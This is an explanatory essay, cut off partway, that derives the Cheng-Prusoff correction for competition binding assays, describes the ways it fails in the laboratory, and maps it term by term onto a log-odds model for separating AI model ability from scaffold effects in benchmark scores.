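# The Cheng-Prusoff Correction and the Estimation of AI Capability from Elicitation-Limited Benchmark Scores

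## How a competition assay yields an intrinsic constant

In pharmacology, the Cheng-Prusoff equation converts a drug's IC50, which depends partly on how a laboratory ran its experiment, into an inhibition constant, Ki, which is a property of the drug and the protein it binds. Pharmacologists need it because two laboratories can test the same drug on the same protein, make no mistakes, and still report IC50s that differ several-fold. The equation is named after Yung-Chi Cheng and William Prusoff, who published the analysis behind it in 1973.

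People who test AI models have a similar problem, because a model's score depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget as well as on the model. Two careful testers can therefore report scores ten points apart for the same model. A pharmacologist can divide out the measuring conditions. Whether AI evaluators can do the same is an open question, and the answer depends on why the division works for drugs. Nobody in either field seems to have published this comparison. The equations are established for drugs, but applying them to AI is an argument by analogy and needs its own evidence.

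A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, including the prompts, tools, retries, token budget (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) and sometimes extra training. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the program around the model that handles most of this. It sends the prompts, runs the tools, stores the model's memory and controls retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. The top six models in SEAL scored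 within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the scaffold moved this one model's score by about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

Those figures come from a vendor's leaderboard, and the size of the effect varies widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three scaffolds in which Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder of two sets of general-assistant tasks differed by up to 28 points, or 14 points if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found a smaller effect. Only one model, Inkling, stood out, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

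### The competition assay

A receptor is a protein, often on the surface of a cell, to which a hormone or drug binds. Any molecule that binds to a receptor is called a ligand. A chemist could attach a radioactive label to a new compound and measure directly how tightly it binds, but doing this for every candidate drug would be slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore usually run a competition assay, in which they label one well-understood ligand, called the probe, and measure how much of each new compound it takes to displace the probe from the receptor.

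The Assay Guidance Manual's *Receptor Binding Assays for HTS and Drug Discovery*, a chapter in a handbook from Eli Lilly and the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, describes the procedure. The experimenter fills a row of small wells with equal amounts of receptor, either as purified protein or as pieces of cell membrane, and adds the same concentration of probe, written [L], to each. The test compound is added at increasing concentrations across the wells, from too low to have a noticeable effect to high enough to displace all the probe from the receptor.

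The assay also includes two kinds of control well. Some contain no test compound and show how much probe binds without competition. Others contain a large excess of unlabelled competitor and show how much probe sticks to things other than the receptor, such as plastic, filters or beads. The experimenter subtracts this background from every reading to get the specific binding.

Molecules of probe and compound then keep attaching to the receptor and falling off, and a reading is useful only once the total amounts attached have stopped changing, which took about ten hours in one of the manual's examples. There are two common ways to take the reading. In a filtration assay, a vacuum pulls the liquid through a filter that traps the receptor and anything attached to it, and the experimenter rinses the filter and counts its radioactivity. A scintillation proximity assay needs no rinsing because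 the receptor sits on beads that give off light when radioactive decay happens close by, so probe on the receptor produces a signal and free probe mostly does not.

On a plot of specific binding against the logarithm of the test compound's concentration, the points fall along an S-shaped curve from 100% towards zero. The IC50 is the concentration at which the curve crosses 50%. If the wells had contained more probe, the compound would have faced more competition, which would have shifted the curve to the right and raised the IC50 even though the compound itself was unchanged.

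Two constants describe the binding. The probe's dissociation constant, Kd, is the free concentration at which the probe, on its own, occupies half the receptors. The laboratory measures it in a separate saturation experiment without the test compound, raising the probe's concentration from about a tenth of the expected Kd to more than ten times Kd and fitting the binding curve as it levels off. The University of Edinburgh's *Glossary terms* (2025) defines the test compound's dissociation constant, Ki, as the concentration that would occupy half of the receptors "if no radioligand was present". For both constants, a lower value means tighter binding. A competition assay always contains the probe, so Ki cannot be read off the plot and must be calculated from the IC50.

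### From the IC50 to Ki

The calculation starts from the law of mass action. At equilibrium, as many molecules attach to the receptor each second as fall off it, and this balance fixes a ratio between free and occupied receptors. Write [R] for the concentration of free receptor, [RL] for receptor with probe on it, [RI] for receptor with test compound on it, and [I] for the concentration of test compound. Then

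Kd = [R] × [L] / [RL]

Ki = [R] × [I] / [RI]

If probe and compound compete for the same site, a receptor can hold one or the other but never both. Every receptor is then free, or holding probe, or holding compound, and the total is [R] + [RL] + [RI]. Dividing [RL] by that total, and using the two ratios to eliminate the receptor concentrations, gives the share of receptors that the probe occupies:

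probe occupancy = [L] / ([L] + Kd × (1 + [I]/Ki))

With no test compound, [I] is zero and the occupancy is [L] / ([L] + Kd). The IC50 is by definition the value of [I] that cuts this in half. The numerator stays the same, so the denominator has to double:

[L] + Kd × (1 + IC50/Ki) = 2 × ([L] + Kd)

Taking [L] + Kd from both sides leaves Kd × IC50/Ki = [L] + Kd, and therefore

IC50 = Ki × (1 + [L]/Kd)

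This is the Cheng-Prusoff equation for a receptor. To correct a measured IC50, the laboratory divides it by 1 + [L]/Kd.

Substituting this result into the occupancy formula gives specific binding, as a fraction of its uninhibited value, as 1 / (1 + [I]/IC50). This fraction is 90% when [I] is one-ninth of the IC50 and 10% when [I] is nine times the IC50, an 81-fold span for any probe at any concentration. Adding more probe therefore shifts the curve along the log-concentration axis without changing its shape. In logarithms, log IC50 = log Ki + log(1 + [L]/Kd), where the first term describes the compound and the second describes the assay conditions. A correction for benchmark scores would need the same structure.

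Suppose a probe has a Kd of 1 nM (nanomolar, a billionth of a mole per litre) and a compound has a Ki of 10 nM. A laboratory that uses 2 nM of probe has a factor of 1 + 2/1 = 3 and measures an IC50 of 30 nM. A laboratory that uses 9 nM of probe has a factor of 10 and measures an IC50 of 100 nM. Each divides its IC50 by its own factor and gets a Ki of 10 nM. The occupancy formula confirms the IC50 of 30 nM. Alone, 2 nM of probe occupies 2/3 of the receptors, and adding 30 nM of compound halves this to 2 / (2 + 1 × 4), or 1/3.

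A weaker compound, with a Ki of 20 nM, would have an IC50 of 60 nM in the laboratory that uses 2 nM of probe. If that laboratory tests only the weaker compound and the one that uses 9 nM of probe tests only the stronger, the published IC50s will be 60 nM and 100 nM, and a reader who compares them will pick the weaker compound. The corrected constants, 20 nM and 10 nM, rank the two correctly.

The size of the correction depends on the probe's concentration, [L], relative to its Kd. When [L] is far below Kd, the correction factor is close to 1 and the IC50 is close to the Ki. The Assay Guidance Manual recommends keeping [L] at or below Kd, so that the factor is at most 2.

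### A published check with two probes

If the equation works, it should give the same constant for a compound whichever probe a laboratory uses. Proudman, Akinaga and Baker (2022) published data for such a comparison in *The affinity and selectivity of α‐adrenoceptor antagonists, antidepressants and antipsychotics*. They measured eleven compounds against two probes, radioactive versions of rauwolscine and RX821002, in living hamster cells that carried one of three human adrenaline receptors (α2A, α2B or α2C). The probes bind with different strengths. Their Kd values at α2A were 2.79 nM for rauwolscine and 4.73 nM for RX821002, and at α2C they were 0.76 nM and 3.60 nM.

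Yohimbine's corrected constant at the α2A receptor was 3.3 nM with rauwolscine as the probe and 2.6 nM with RX821002 (reported as logarithms, −8.48 and −8.58). Testing eleven compounds at three receptors gives 33 such pairs. More than half agree to within 0.10 log units, a factor of about 1.26. The largest difference, for JP1302 at α2C, is a factor of 2.2.

In 25 of the 33 pairs, the RX821002 probe gave the tighter binding. A small error in a probe's Kd or concentration could produce this pattern, because it would shift the constants of all the compounds at a given receptor in the same direction.

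This is a fairly mild test of the equation because the corrections were small. In the curves that Proudman and colleagues plot for the compound BRL44408, the rauwolscine probe was at 0.99 nM, which gives correction factors of about 1.4 at α2A, 1.1 at α2B and 2.3 at α2C. Even these small corrections change the compound's apparent selectivity. BRL44408 binds α2A about 9 times more tightly than α2C. The paper reports corrected constants and no IC50s, but applying the equation in reverse at this probe concentration gives IC50s whose ratio is about 16. A chemist who relied on those IC50s would have thought the compound much more selective than it is, only because the same concentration of probe occupies a larger fraction of α2C than of α2A.

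The equation removes only the influence of the probe. Ki is therefore intrinsic in the limited sense that it does not depend on which probe the laboratory chose or how much it used. It still depends on the receptor and the solution. Proudman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of buffer, the salt solution in the wells, altered the measured affinity of rauwolscine itself fivefold.

### Enzymes, and why the mechanism matters

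The 1973 paper was about enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions of other molecules, called substrates. An inhibitor slows the enzyme down. In *Relationship between the inhibition constant (KI) and the concentration of inhibitor*, Cheng and Prusoff (1973) analysed how Ki relates to the I50, the concentration of inhibitor that halves the speed of the reaction at a given substrate concentration. They covered reactions with one substrate and with two, under several mechanisms of inhibition, and cautioned against using I50 values indiscriminately. In the one-substrate case, the substrate, at concentration [S], replaces the probe of a receptor assay, and Km replaces Kd. Km, the Michaelis constant, is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its top speed.

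An enzyme is either free or bound to its substrate in a complex, and types of inhibitor differ in which form they bind. A competitive inhibitor binds only the free enzyme, usually where the substrate would bind, according to the Assay Guidance Manual's *Summary of competitive, non-competitive and uncompetitive inhibition models*. A noncompetitive inhibitor binds both forms equally well, and an uncompetitive inhibitor binds only the complex.

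For a reaction with a single substrate, the I50 in all three cases equals Ki divided by the fraction of the enzyme that, before any inhibitor is added, is in a form the inhibitor can bind. If only a tenth of the enzyme is in that form, halving the reaction rate takes an inhibitor concentration of ten times Ki. The formulas in the table follow from the fraction of enzyme that is free, Km / (Km + [S]), and the fraction bound to substrate, [S] / (Km + [S]). The last column applies each formula to an I50 of 100 nM measured at a substrate concentration of nine times Km.

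| Mechanism | What the inhibitor binds | Formula | Ki from an I50 of 100 nM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Free enzyme only | I50 = Ki × (1 + [S]/Km) | 10 nM |
| Noncompetitive | Free enzyme and complex equally | I50 = Ki | 100 nM |
| Uncompetitive | Complex only | I50 = Ki × (1 + Km/[S]) | 90 nM |

The abstract of the 1973 paper differs on the uncompetitive case, giving Ki as equal to I50, as in the noncompetitive case. That is true only when the substrate is so concentrated that nearly all the enzyme is bound to it, which makes Km/[S] negligible. Brandt, Laux and Yates (1987) state that when [S] equals Km, Ki is half of I50 for both competitive and uncompetitive inhibitors, which agrees with the table's formulas.

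So the same I50 of 100 nM can correspond to a constant of 10, 90 or 100 nM, and measuring the I50 more precisely will not show which. Using the wrong formula can also be worse than making no correction. A noncompetitive inhibitor has the same I50 at every substrate concentration, so laboratories using different substrate concentrations would agree on its value without any correction. If they all applied the competitive formula, each would divide by a different factor and get a different constant for the same compound.

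Repeating the measurement at several substrate concentrations can reveal the mechanism. As [S] increases, the I50 rises for a competitive inhibitor, stays constant for a noncompetitive one, and falls for an uncompetitive one. A single experiment at [S] = Km cannot distinguish competitive from uncompetitive inhibition, because both formulas then give a factor of 2. Similarly, an evaluator with one score from one scaffold cannot tell from that score how the scaffold and the model combined to produce it.

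### What the correction relies on

The competition curve supplies only one useful number, its position, which equals Ki multiplied by 1 + [L]/Kd. A tight-binding compound against a lot of probe and a weaker compound against less probe can therefore produce identical curves. The laboratory can distinguish them only because it measures the probe's concentration, [L], by counting the radioactivity in a sample of the probe solution, and gets Kd from the saturation experiment. GraphPad's standard curve-fitting software can fit Ki directly, without reporting an IC50, but the user must first enter [L] and Kd as constants.

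Those outside measurements also contain errors. In one example, the Assay Guidance Manual gives a probe's Kd as 79 pM (picomolar, a thousandth of a nanomolar) from a saturation experiment, then checks it with a competition assay that uses the unlabeled probe as the test compound. Ki and Kd are then the same constant, and the equation simplifies to IC50 = Kd + [L]. The measured IC50 was 150 pM and the probe concentration was 38 pM, so Kd is 112 pM; the manual's full curve fit gives 109 pM. The two methods disagree by nearly 40%. For another compound tested with 38 pM of probe, the correction factor would be 1.48 using the saturation value and 1.35 using the competition value, a difference of only about 10%. A low probe concentration keeps the correction small and also reduces the effect of errors in Kd.

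The factor 1 + [L]/Kd follows from mass action and the assumption of a single shared site, rather than from a fit to measured IC50s. It has no coefficient to adjust, so it applies to a new compound as well as to an old one. A curve that takes much more or much less than an 81-fold range of concentration to fall from 90% to 10% is evidence that something in the derivation does not hold for that assay. The manual lists further conditions, including a single class of binding sites, a mixture at equilibrium, and so little receptor that binding does not deplete the free probe. Laboratories sometimes break these conditions, and the equation then gives a wrong constant.

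Both [L] and Kd describe the probe rather than the compound under test, so every competitive compound in one assay gets the same correction factor. The Assay Guidance Manual illustrates this with a profile of five drugs in which the probe's concentration equals its Kd, so each drug's Ki is exactly half its IC50. The correction leaves the ratio between any two drugs' values unchanged, so the manual can compute relative affinities directly from the IC50s. A chemist who only wants to rank the compounds on one plate does not need the equation. It is needed to compare results from assays with different probes or different amounts of probe, or to compare one drug's affinity for two receptors, as with BRL44408.

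## When the Cheng-Prusoff correction gives wrong answers in the laboratory

The Cheng-Prusoff correction works well when an assay meets its conditions. One large test involved the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down many drugs in the liver. Drug companies measure how strongly each new compound inhibits these enzymes, because a patient who takes a strong inhibitor may clear other medicines too slowly. In *The Reliability of Estimating Ki Values for Direct, Reversible Inhibition of Cytochrome*, Haupt, Kazmi and colleagues reviewed 343 experiments for which they had both an IC50 and a separately measured Ki. The IC50 experiments used a substrate concentration equal to Km, so correcting for a competitive inhibitor meant halving the IC50. The Ki experiments used several substrate concentrations above and below Km. Reactions ran for only five minutes, so the enzyme used up little of the inhibitor,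 and the wells contained very little liver material for the inhibitor to stick to.

IC50/2 was within a factor of 2 of the measured Ki in 316 cases (92%), and only one prediction missed by more than a factor of 3. The 92% figure is weak evidence for the correction, because the correction itself only changes each value by a factor of 2. The correlation of 0.940 between predicted and measured values is no evidence for it, since dividing every IC50 by 2 leaves the correlation unchanged. The average fold error of 1.10 is more informative, because it would have been around 2 without the halving.

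Thirteen of the Ki values belonged to noncompetitive inhibitors, for which Ki equals the IC50, so halving the IC50 is a mistake. Their average fold error was 1.85, close to the twofold error that theory predicts. (The abstract calls these predictions overestimates, but halving underestimates Ki and overestimates the inhibitor's strength.) Running the assay at Km limited the error, because the competitive formula divides the IC50 by a larger number at higher substrate concentrations. Other mechanisms have no simple formula, and Masson and Pashirova (2026), in *Quantification of Enzyme–Inhibitor Pharmacological Actions*, warn that IC50s can be misleading when an inhibitor acts at a second site on the enzyme or blocks it only partially.

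### Too much receptor

The derivation assumes that the free concentration of probe or compound in a well equals the concentration added. This is nearly true when receptor is scarce. When receptor is plentiful, or a compound binds so tightly that the experimenter adds very little of it, a large share of the molecules binds to the receptor, which pharmacologists call depletion.

Suppose a well contains 1 nM of a probe whose Kd is 1 nM, and the test compound has a Ki of 1 nM. The equation predicts an IC50 of 2 nM. If the well also contains 3 nM of receptor, the true figure is about three times higher:

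- With no compound present, 0.70 nM of the probe is on the receptor and 0.30 nM is free.
- At half the original binding, 0.35 nM is on the receptor and 0.65 nM is free. The definition of Kd then fixes the free receptor at 0.54 nM.
- The other 2.12 nM of receptor must be holding compound. By the definition of Ki, this requires 3.95 nM of free compound.
- The experimenter has to add both amounts, so the IC50 is 6.07 nM. Dividing by 2 gives a Ki of 3.0 nM instead of 1 nM.

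Correcting only for the compound bound to the receptor would not fix this. Half of 3.95 nM is still about twice the true Ki, because the displaced probe returns to solution and competes again. The probe's free concentration more than doubles between the start and the midpoint.

Pharmacologists worked out exact corrections in the 1970s and 1980s. Munson and Rodbard (1988), in *An exact correction to the "Cheng-Prusoff" correction*, gave a formula that works from the total amount of compound added, so the experimenter need not know how much of it stays free. It uses y0, the ratio of bound to free probe when no compound is present, and the total probe concentration, [L]T:

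Ki = IC50 / (1 + [L]T × (y0 + 2) / (2 × Kd × (y0 + 1)) + y0) − Kd × y0 / (y0 + 2)

In the example y0 is 2.30, and the formula converts the IC50 of 6.07 nM back to a Ki of 1 nM. When y0 is close to zero, the formula reduces to the Cheng-Prusoff equation. Horovitz and Levitzki (1987), in *An accurate method for determination of receptor-ligand and enzyme-inhibitor dissociation constants*, derived another exact equation, for enzymes as well as receptors. Researchers can also use its straight-line form to test whether the binding is competitive.

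Depletion can bias Ki in either direction. Kagawa University's *On the Calculation Formula for the Binding Inhibition Constant Ki* (2025) simulates an assay with 3.45 nM of receptor and 17 nM of a probe whose Kd is 0.53 nM. For a compound with a true Ki of 0.05 nM, the Cheng-Prusoff equation gives 0.098 nM because more than half of the compound is bound to the receptor at the midpoint. For a weak compound with a Ki of 100 nM, the equation gives 91 nM. Depletion of this compound has little effect because so much of it is present, but only 13.7 nM of the probe is free at the start, so using 17 nM makes the correction factor too large. At a Ki of 0.5 nM, the two errors nearly cancel and the equation gives 0.508 nM.

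A laboratory that checked this assay with the 0.5 nM compound would wrongly conclude that the correction worked for all the compounds. The calculated constants rank the compounds correctly but distort the ratios between them. The tightest and weakest compounds differ 2,000-fold in Ki but only about 930-fold in the calculated constants.

The simplest remedy is to use less receptor. If that would make the signal too weak to read, Kagawa University recommends either using the exact formula or subtracting half the receptor concentration from the IC50 and using the free probe concentrations in the correction factor. Neither method helps at very high receptor concentrations. In direct binding experiments, once the fixed component is far more concentrated than its Kd, the midpoint of the curve reflects only the amount of that component. *How to measure and evaluate binding affinities* (Jarmoskaite,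 AlSadhan and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an exact fit to typical data still works up to about a tenfold excess over the Kd. It also recommends repeating the experiment with different amounts of the fixed component, since a valid constant should not change. Only 5% of the 100 published studies of proteins binding RNA that it reviewed reported doing this or something equivalent.

### Stopping too early

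The equation also assumes equilibrium, which tightly binding molecules take a long time to reach. The time depends mainly on how slowly molecules fall off the receptor. Jarmoskaite and colleagues calculate that, for molecules that bind as fast as they can collide, a pair with a Kd of 1 µM needs 40 milliseconds and a pair with a Kd of 1 pM needs ten hours. Many pairs bind more slowly and need longer. Yet nearly 90% of the incubation times in their survey were an hour or less, and 70 of the 100 studies did not report varying the time. The gene-editing protein Cas12a needed more than 100 hours, and its true Kd was 1,000 times lower than a published value measured after a much shorter incubation.

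In a direct binding experiment, stopping early always makes binding look too weak. In a competition assay the bias can go either way, because probe and compound approach equilibrium at different speeds. A compound that binds faster than the probe occupies more than its eventual share of receptors at first, so its early IC50 is too low. *Fluorescence based HTS-compatible ligand binding assays for dopamine D3 receptors in baculovirus* preparations reports this pattern for six well-known ligands, including dopamine and haloperidol, whose IC50s all rose with time. A compound that leaves the receptor slowly tends to show the opposite error. In simulations by Georgi, Dubrovskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for improved performance of competition association assays analysed with the Motulsky–Mahan's*, model, affinity came out at least threefold too weak when the incubation lasted half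 the compound's residence time or less. (Residence time is how long a molecule stays on the receptor on average.)

The usual fix is to use a fast-binding probe and wait until the IC50 stops changing. *Use of a new proximity assay (NanoBRET) to investigate the ligand‐binding characteristics* tested three fluorescent probes on a β1-adrenaline receptor and found no significant differences between the corrected constants they gave after two hours. If waiting is impractical, GraphPad's software can fit binding over time and calculate Ki from how fast the compound binds and releases, provided there are plenty of early readings. An irreversible inhibitor never reaches equilibrium, so its IC50 depends on the incubation time however long the experimenter waits.

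### The FMC63 dispute

FMC63 is an antibody that binds CD19, a protein on the surface of some leukaemia and lymphoma cells. A fragment of it guides most approved CAR T therapies, in which doctors engineer a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer. Published values for the fragment's Kd ranged from 0.3 to 47 nM. These were direct measurements that did not use the Cheng-Prusoff equation, but if a laboratory used such a molecule as a probe, the error in the probe's Kd would affect every Ki calculated with the equation.

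In *Solving the mystery of the FMC63-CD19 affinity*, Seigner, Zajc and colleagues (2023) deliberately reproduced much of this spread. They mixed the fragment with a typical number of leukaemia cells for half an hour and measured a Kd of 1.8 nM. With four hours and enough fragment to prevent depletion, they measured 0.22 nM. When they reversed the roles and added soluble CD19 to CAR T cells, they measured 14 nM under poor conditions and 0.79 nM under better ones.

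However, the longest wait and the least depletion did not give the best answer, because about a fifth of the soluble fragments had joined into pairs. A pair can bind a cell with two binding sites at once, which makes the binding look tighter than it is. The team most trusts the value of 2 to 6 nM from surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that needs no equilibrium because it tracks molecules as they attach to a chip and leave it. In that measurement, the soluble partner was CD19 in single copies. When the team instead fixed CD19 to the chip and added the fragment, the Kd fell from 5.1 to 0.91 nM.

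The crude half-hour result of 1.8 nM is therefore closer to the preferred range than the careful four-hour result of 0.22 nM. This is probably because the early stop and the depletion made binding look weaker, partly offsetting the pairing, which made it look stronger. Temperature may also have contributed, since the cell experiments ran at 4 °C and the chip at 25 °C.

### Curves with the wrong slope

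A competition curve that falls from 90% to 10% over the usual 81-fold range of concentration has a Hill slope, a measure of steepness, of 1. A shallower curve often means that the probe is binding to more than one kind of site. Suppose half the sites bind the compound with a Ki of 1 nM and half with a Ki of 100 nM, and a trace of probe binds both kinds equally. The IC50 is 10 nM, which is ten times the Ki of one site and a tenth of the Ki of the other. The Cheng-Prusoff equation converts it to a Ki of about 10 nM, which neither site has. The problem is visible in the shape of the curve, which now falls from 90% to 10% over about a 1,650-fold range.

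The solution is to fit two sites and correct each separately. *Cannabidiol is a partial agonist at dopamine D2High receptors, predicting its antipsychotic clinical dose* did this after testing statistically whether two sites fitted better than one. Separating the sites can be difficult with real data. Person and Wells (2011) simulated a receptor with two sites whose constants for nicotine were 0.84 and 775 nM. Binding to the weak site was easy to confuse with probe sticking to other material, because both can grow in proportion to the probe's concentration. Ligand depletion also made the curves steeper and merged their two steps into one, although in some simulations it helped to distinguish the weak site from the background.

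Cooperative binding, in which one bound molecule makes it easier for the next to bind, can also make a curve steeper than normal. An unusually steep or shallow slope is not enough by itself to tell whether Ki is too high or too low.

### Measuring a response instead of binding

A functional assay measures what a cell or tissue does when a drug binds, such as contracting or passing an electric current. The experimenter adds a fixed concentration of an agonist (a drug that activates the receptor) and then increasing amounts of an antagonist (a drug that blocks it) until the response halves. In *The Cheng-Prusoff relationship*, Craig (1993) criticised the practice of treating the agonist as the probe and applying the Cheng-Prusoff equation. Leff and Dougall (1993) added to the criticism in *Further concerns over Cheng-Prusoff analysis*.

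One problem is that half the maximum response rarely corresponds to half the receptors being occupied. Many tissues amplify the signal, so an agonist with a Kd of 100 nM might produce half its maximum response at 1 nM (its EC50). If the agonist is at 5 nM and its response curve has a Hill slope of 1, the antagonist's IC50 is 1 + 5/1, or 6, times its Ki. A chemist who uses the agonist's Kd instead of its EC50 will divide the IC50 by only 1 + 5/100, or 1.05, and get a Ki nearly six times too high.

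Using the EC50 instead solves this only if the agonist's response curve has a slope of 1. For a slope of n and an agonist concentration [A], the corrected formula is

Ki = IC50 / ((2 + ([A]/EC50)^n)^(1/n) − 1)

When the slope n is 1, the divisor is 1 + [A]/EC50, which equals 2 if the agonist is at its EC50. At that concentration, the right divisor is 0.73 for a slope of 2 and 8 for a slope of 0.5, so dividing by 2 makes Ki 2.7 times too low in the first case and four times too high in the second. *The muscarinic antagonists scopolamine and atropine are competitive antagonists at 5-HT3 receptors* applied a modification of this kind to currents in egg cells that carried a serotonin receptor.

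Lazareno and Birdsall (1993), in *Estimation of competitive antagonist affinity from functional inhibition curves*, called the usual correction theoretically invalid and tested an alternative on four muscarinic receptors. At the IC50, the antagonist halves the response to the agonist. The experimenter uses the agonist's own curve to find the lower concentration that gives this halved response without the antagonist. The dose ratio is the agonist concentration in the assay divided by this lower one, and Ki is the IC50 divided by one less than the dose ratio. If 10 nM of agonist with the antagonist produces the same response as 2 nM without it, the dose ratio is 5 and Ki is a quarter of the IC50. The method does not need the agonist's Kd or any particular slope, and they found it accurate.

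### Two checks on the correction

A laboratory can test the correction by repeating a binding assay at several probe concentrations. The Cheng-Prusoff equation can be written as

IC50 = Ki + (Ki/Kd) × [L]

so a plot of IC50 against [L] should be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at Ki. The two IC50s in the earlier worked example, 30 nM with 2 nM of probe and 100 nM with 9 nM, lie on a line that meets the axis at the compound's Ki of 10 nM. Running AI models at several strengths of elicitation would be a comparable check on a correction for benchmark scores.

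The intercept divided by the slope should also equal the probe's Kd, which the laboratory already knows from its saturation experiment. This second check is needed because a straight line can still have the wrong intercept. In the Kagawa simulation, the tightest-binding compound has a Ki of 0.05 nM. At probe concentrations between 50 and 100 nM, its IC50s lie almost exactly on a line, but the line meets the axis at about 1.6 nM, more than 30 times the true Ki, because every IC50 includes roughly half the receptor concentration. The depletion shows up when the intercept is divided by the slope, which gives a Kd of about 17 nM instead of the true 0.53 nM.

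At low probe concentrations, depletion makes the IC50 depart from the straight line that the Cheng-Prusoff equation predicts. Du (2024), in *Binding Curve Viewer*, simulated 50 nM of receptor, a probe with a Kd of 5 nM and a compound with a Ki of 100 nM, and found that the IC50 fell and then rose as the probe concentration decreased. Solving the mass-action equations for that case gives a minimum of about 1,000 nM and a rise to about 1,150 nM with only a trace of probe, where the Cheng-Prusoff equation predicts 100 nM. With so much receptor, the compound has to occupy about 92% of it to displace half the bound probe. Using very little probe normally keeps the correction small, but it does not prevent this error when there is too much receptor.

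The probe concentrations must also cover a wide enough range. If they all lie below a fifth of Kd, the predicted IC50s differ by less than 20%, and ordinary noise can hide the slope. In a related example, *From Signals to Measurands* (Schnell, 2026) reports simulated experiments on an enzyme with a Km of 50 µM. When the substrate started at a fifth of Km, the curve fitted well, but the estimates of Km ranged from about 15 µM to 10,000 µM, the upper limit of the search. When the substrate started at four times Km, the estimates ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 µM.

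For functional assays the standard check is Schild analysis, named after the pharmacologist Heinz Schild. The experimenter measures the agonist's whole response curve, first alone and then with several fixed concentrations of antagonist, [B]. A competitive antagonist should move the curve to the right without changing its slope or its maximum, because enough extra agonist can always win the receptors back. The size of the move is the dose ratio, and for a competitive antagonist

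dose ratio = 1 + [B]/Ki

An antagonist with a Ki of 10 nM should give dose ratios of 2, 4 and 11 at 10, 30 and 100 nM. Plotting the logarithm of the dose ratio minus 1 against the logarithm of the antagonist concentration, [B], should give a straight line with a slope of 1 that crosses zero where [B] equals Ki. If the dose-response curves are not parallel, or the line has a different slope, the data do not reflect simple competition at equilibrium, and the laboratory should not report a Ki from the formula.

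A compound can pass the Schild test without being a competitive antagonist. *Identification of a Novel Allosteric Site at the M5 Muscarinic Acetylcholine Receptor* examined ML375, which weakens the binding of acetylcholine, the receptor's natural agonist, by binding at a different site. Its effect was still indistinguishable from competition, with a Schild slope not significantly different from 1. In the standard model of such compounds, the dose ratio eventually levels off as the concentration rises. A compound that can weaken the agonist's binding at most 100-fold never produces a dose ratio above 100, but at the concentration where a competitive antagonist would give a ratio of 10, it gives 9.2. An experimenter who tests no higher concentrations could easily mistake it for a competitive antagonist.

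## An equation of the same form for benchmark scores

In a valid competition assay, adding more probe shifts the whole curve along the log-concentration axis by an amount the laboratory can calculate. A similar correction for benchmark scores needs a scale on which a scaffold could shift all of a model's results by a calculable amount. Percentages are unsuitable because they stop at 100%, so a scaffold that raises one model's score from 50% to 62% cannot add the same 12 points to a model that already scores 95%.

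Statisticians usually handle this with log-odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 62% has 0.49 and 90% has 2.20. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which changes probabilities near 50% much more than those near 0% or 100%. Adding 0.49 takes 50% to 62%, 90% to about 94% and 99% to 99.4%, and no finite addition reaches 100%.

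### Ability, difficulty and the scaffold

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for human test-takers in 1960 that uses this scale. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 1 higher succeeds 73% of the time. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook that applies such models to AI, stresses that difficulty cancels when two test-takers face the same question. If model A is 1 unit abler than model B, its odds of success are 2.72 times B's on every task. For example, A succeeds 23% of the time on a task where B succeeds 10% of the time.

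On benchmarks that require tools, the test-taker is a model inside a scaffold. Truong and Koyejo warn that an "ability" estimated from such runs belongs partly to the scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, therefore split it in two:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold − difficulty

They wanted to combine the leaderboards of four coding benchmarks. The same model-scaffold combination seldom appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do, so the split between model and scaffold makes it possible to link the data. It also gives predictions for combinations that nobody has run.

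The equation assumes additivity, meaning that a scaffold shifts every model by the same amount. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) adds a pair term for whatever the model and scaffold do not explain separately. Additivity is the special case in which the pair term is always zero.

Bulut's results give some support for adding effects as log-odds instead of percentages. He predicted the scores of 36 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each run combined a model and a scaffold that appeared separately, but never together, in the rest of the data. Adding effects as log-odds missed the true score by 7.4 points on average, and adding them as percentages missed by 13.7. The choice of scale may not explain the whole difference, because the log-odds fit also pulls poorly supported effects towards the average and the percentage rule does not. The plain mean of the same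 model's other runs, which ignores the scaffold, missed by only 7.2 points.

### The match, term by term

Specific binding, as a fraction of its uninhibited value, is B/B0 = 1/(1 + [I]/IC50). The odds corresponding to this fraction are the probe still bound divided by the probe displaced, which works out as IC50/[I]. Taking logarithms and replacing the IC50 with Ki × (1 + [L]/Kd) gives

log-odds of B/B0 = ln Ki + ln(1 + [L]/Kd) − ln[I]

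This is only algebra, but it puts the binding curve in the same form as the equation of Ge and colleagues. The table sets out the analogy term by term.

| Competition assay | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the binding that remains | Log-odds of success |
| ln Ki (the compound) | Model ability |
| ln(1 + [L]/Kd) (the assay conditions) | Scaffold effect |
| ln[I] (how much compound is in the well) | Task difficulty |
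| ln IC50 | Difficulty at which this model, in this scaffold, succeeds half the time |

If a compound has a Ki of 10 nM, the correction factor is 3 and the well contains 15 nM of the compound, the right-hand side is 2.30 + 1.10 − 2.71, or 0.69. This corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so two-thirds of the binding remains. Similarly, a model with an ability of 2.30 in a scaffold that adds 1.10 would solve a task of difficulty 2.71 two-thirds of the time.

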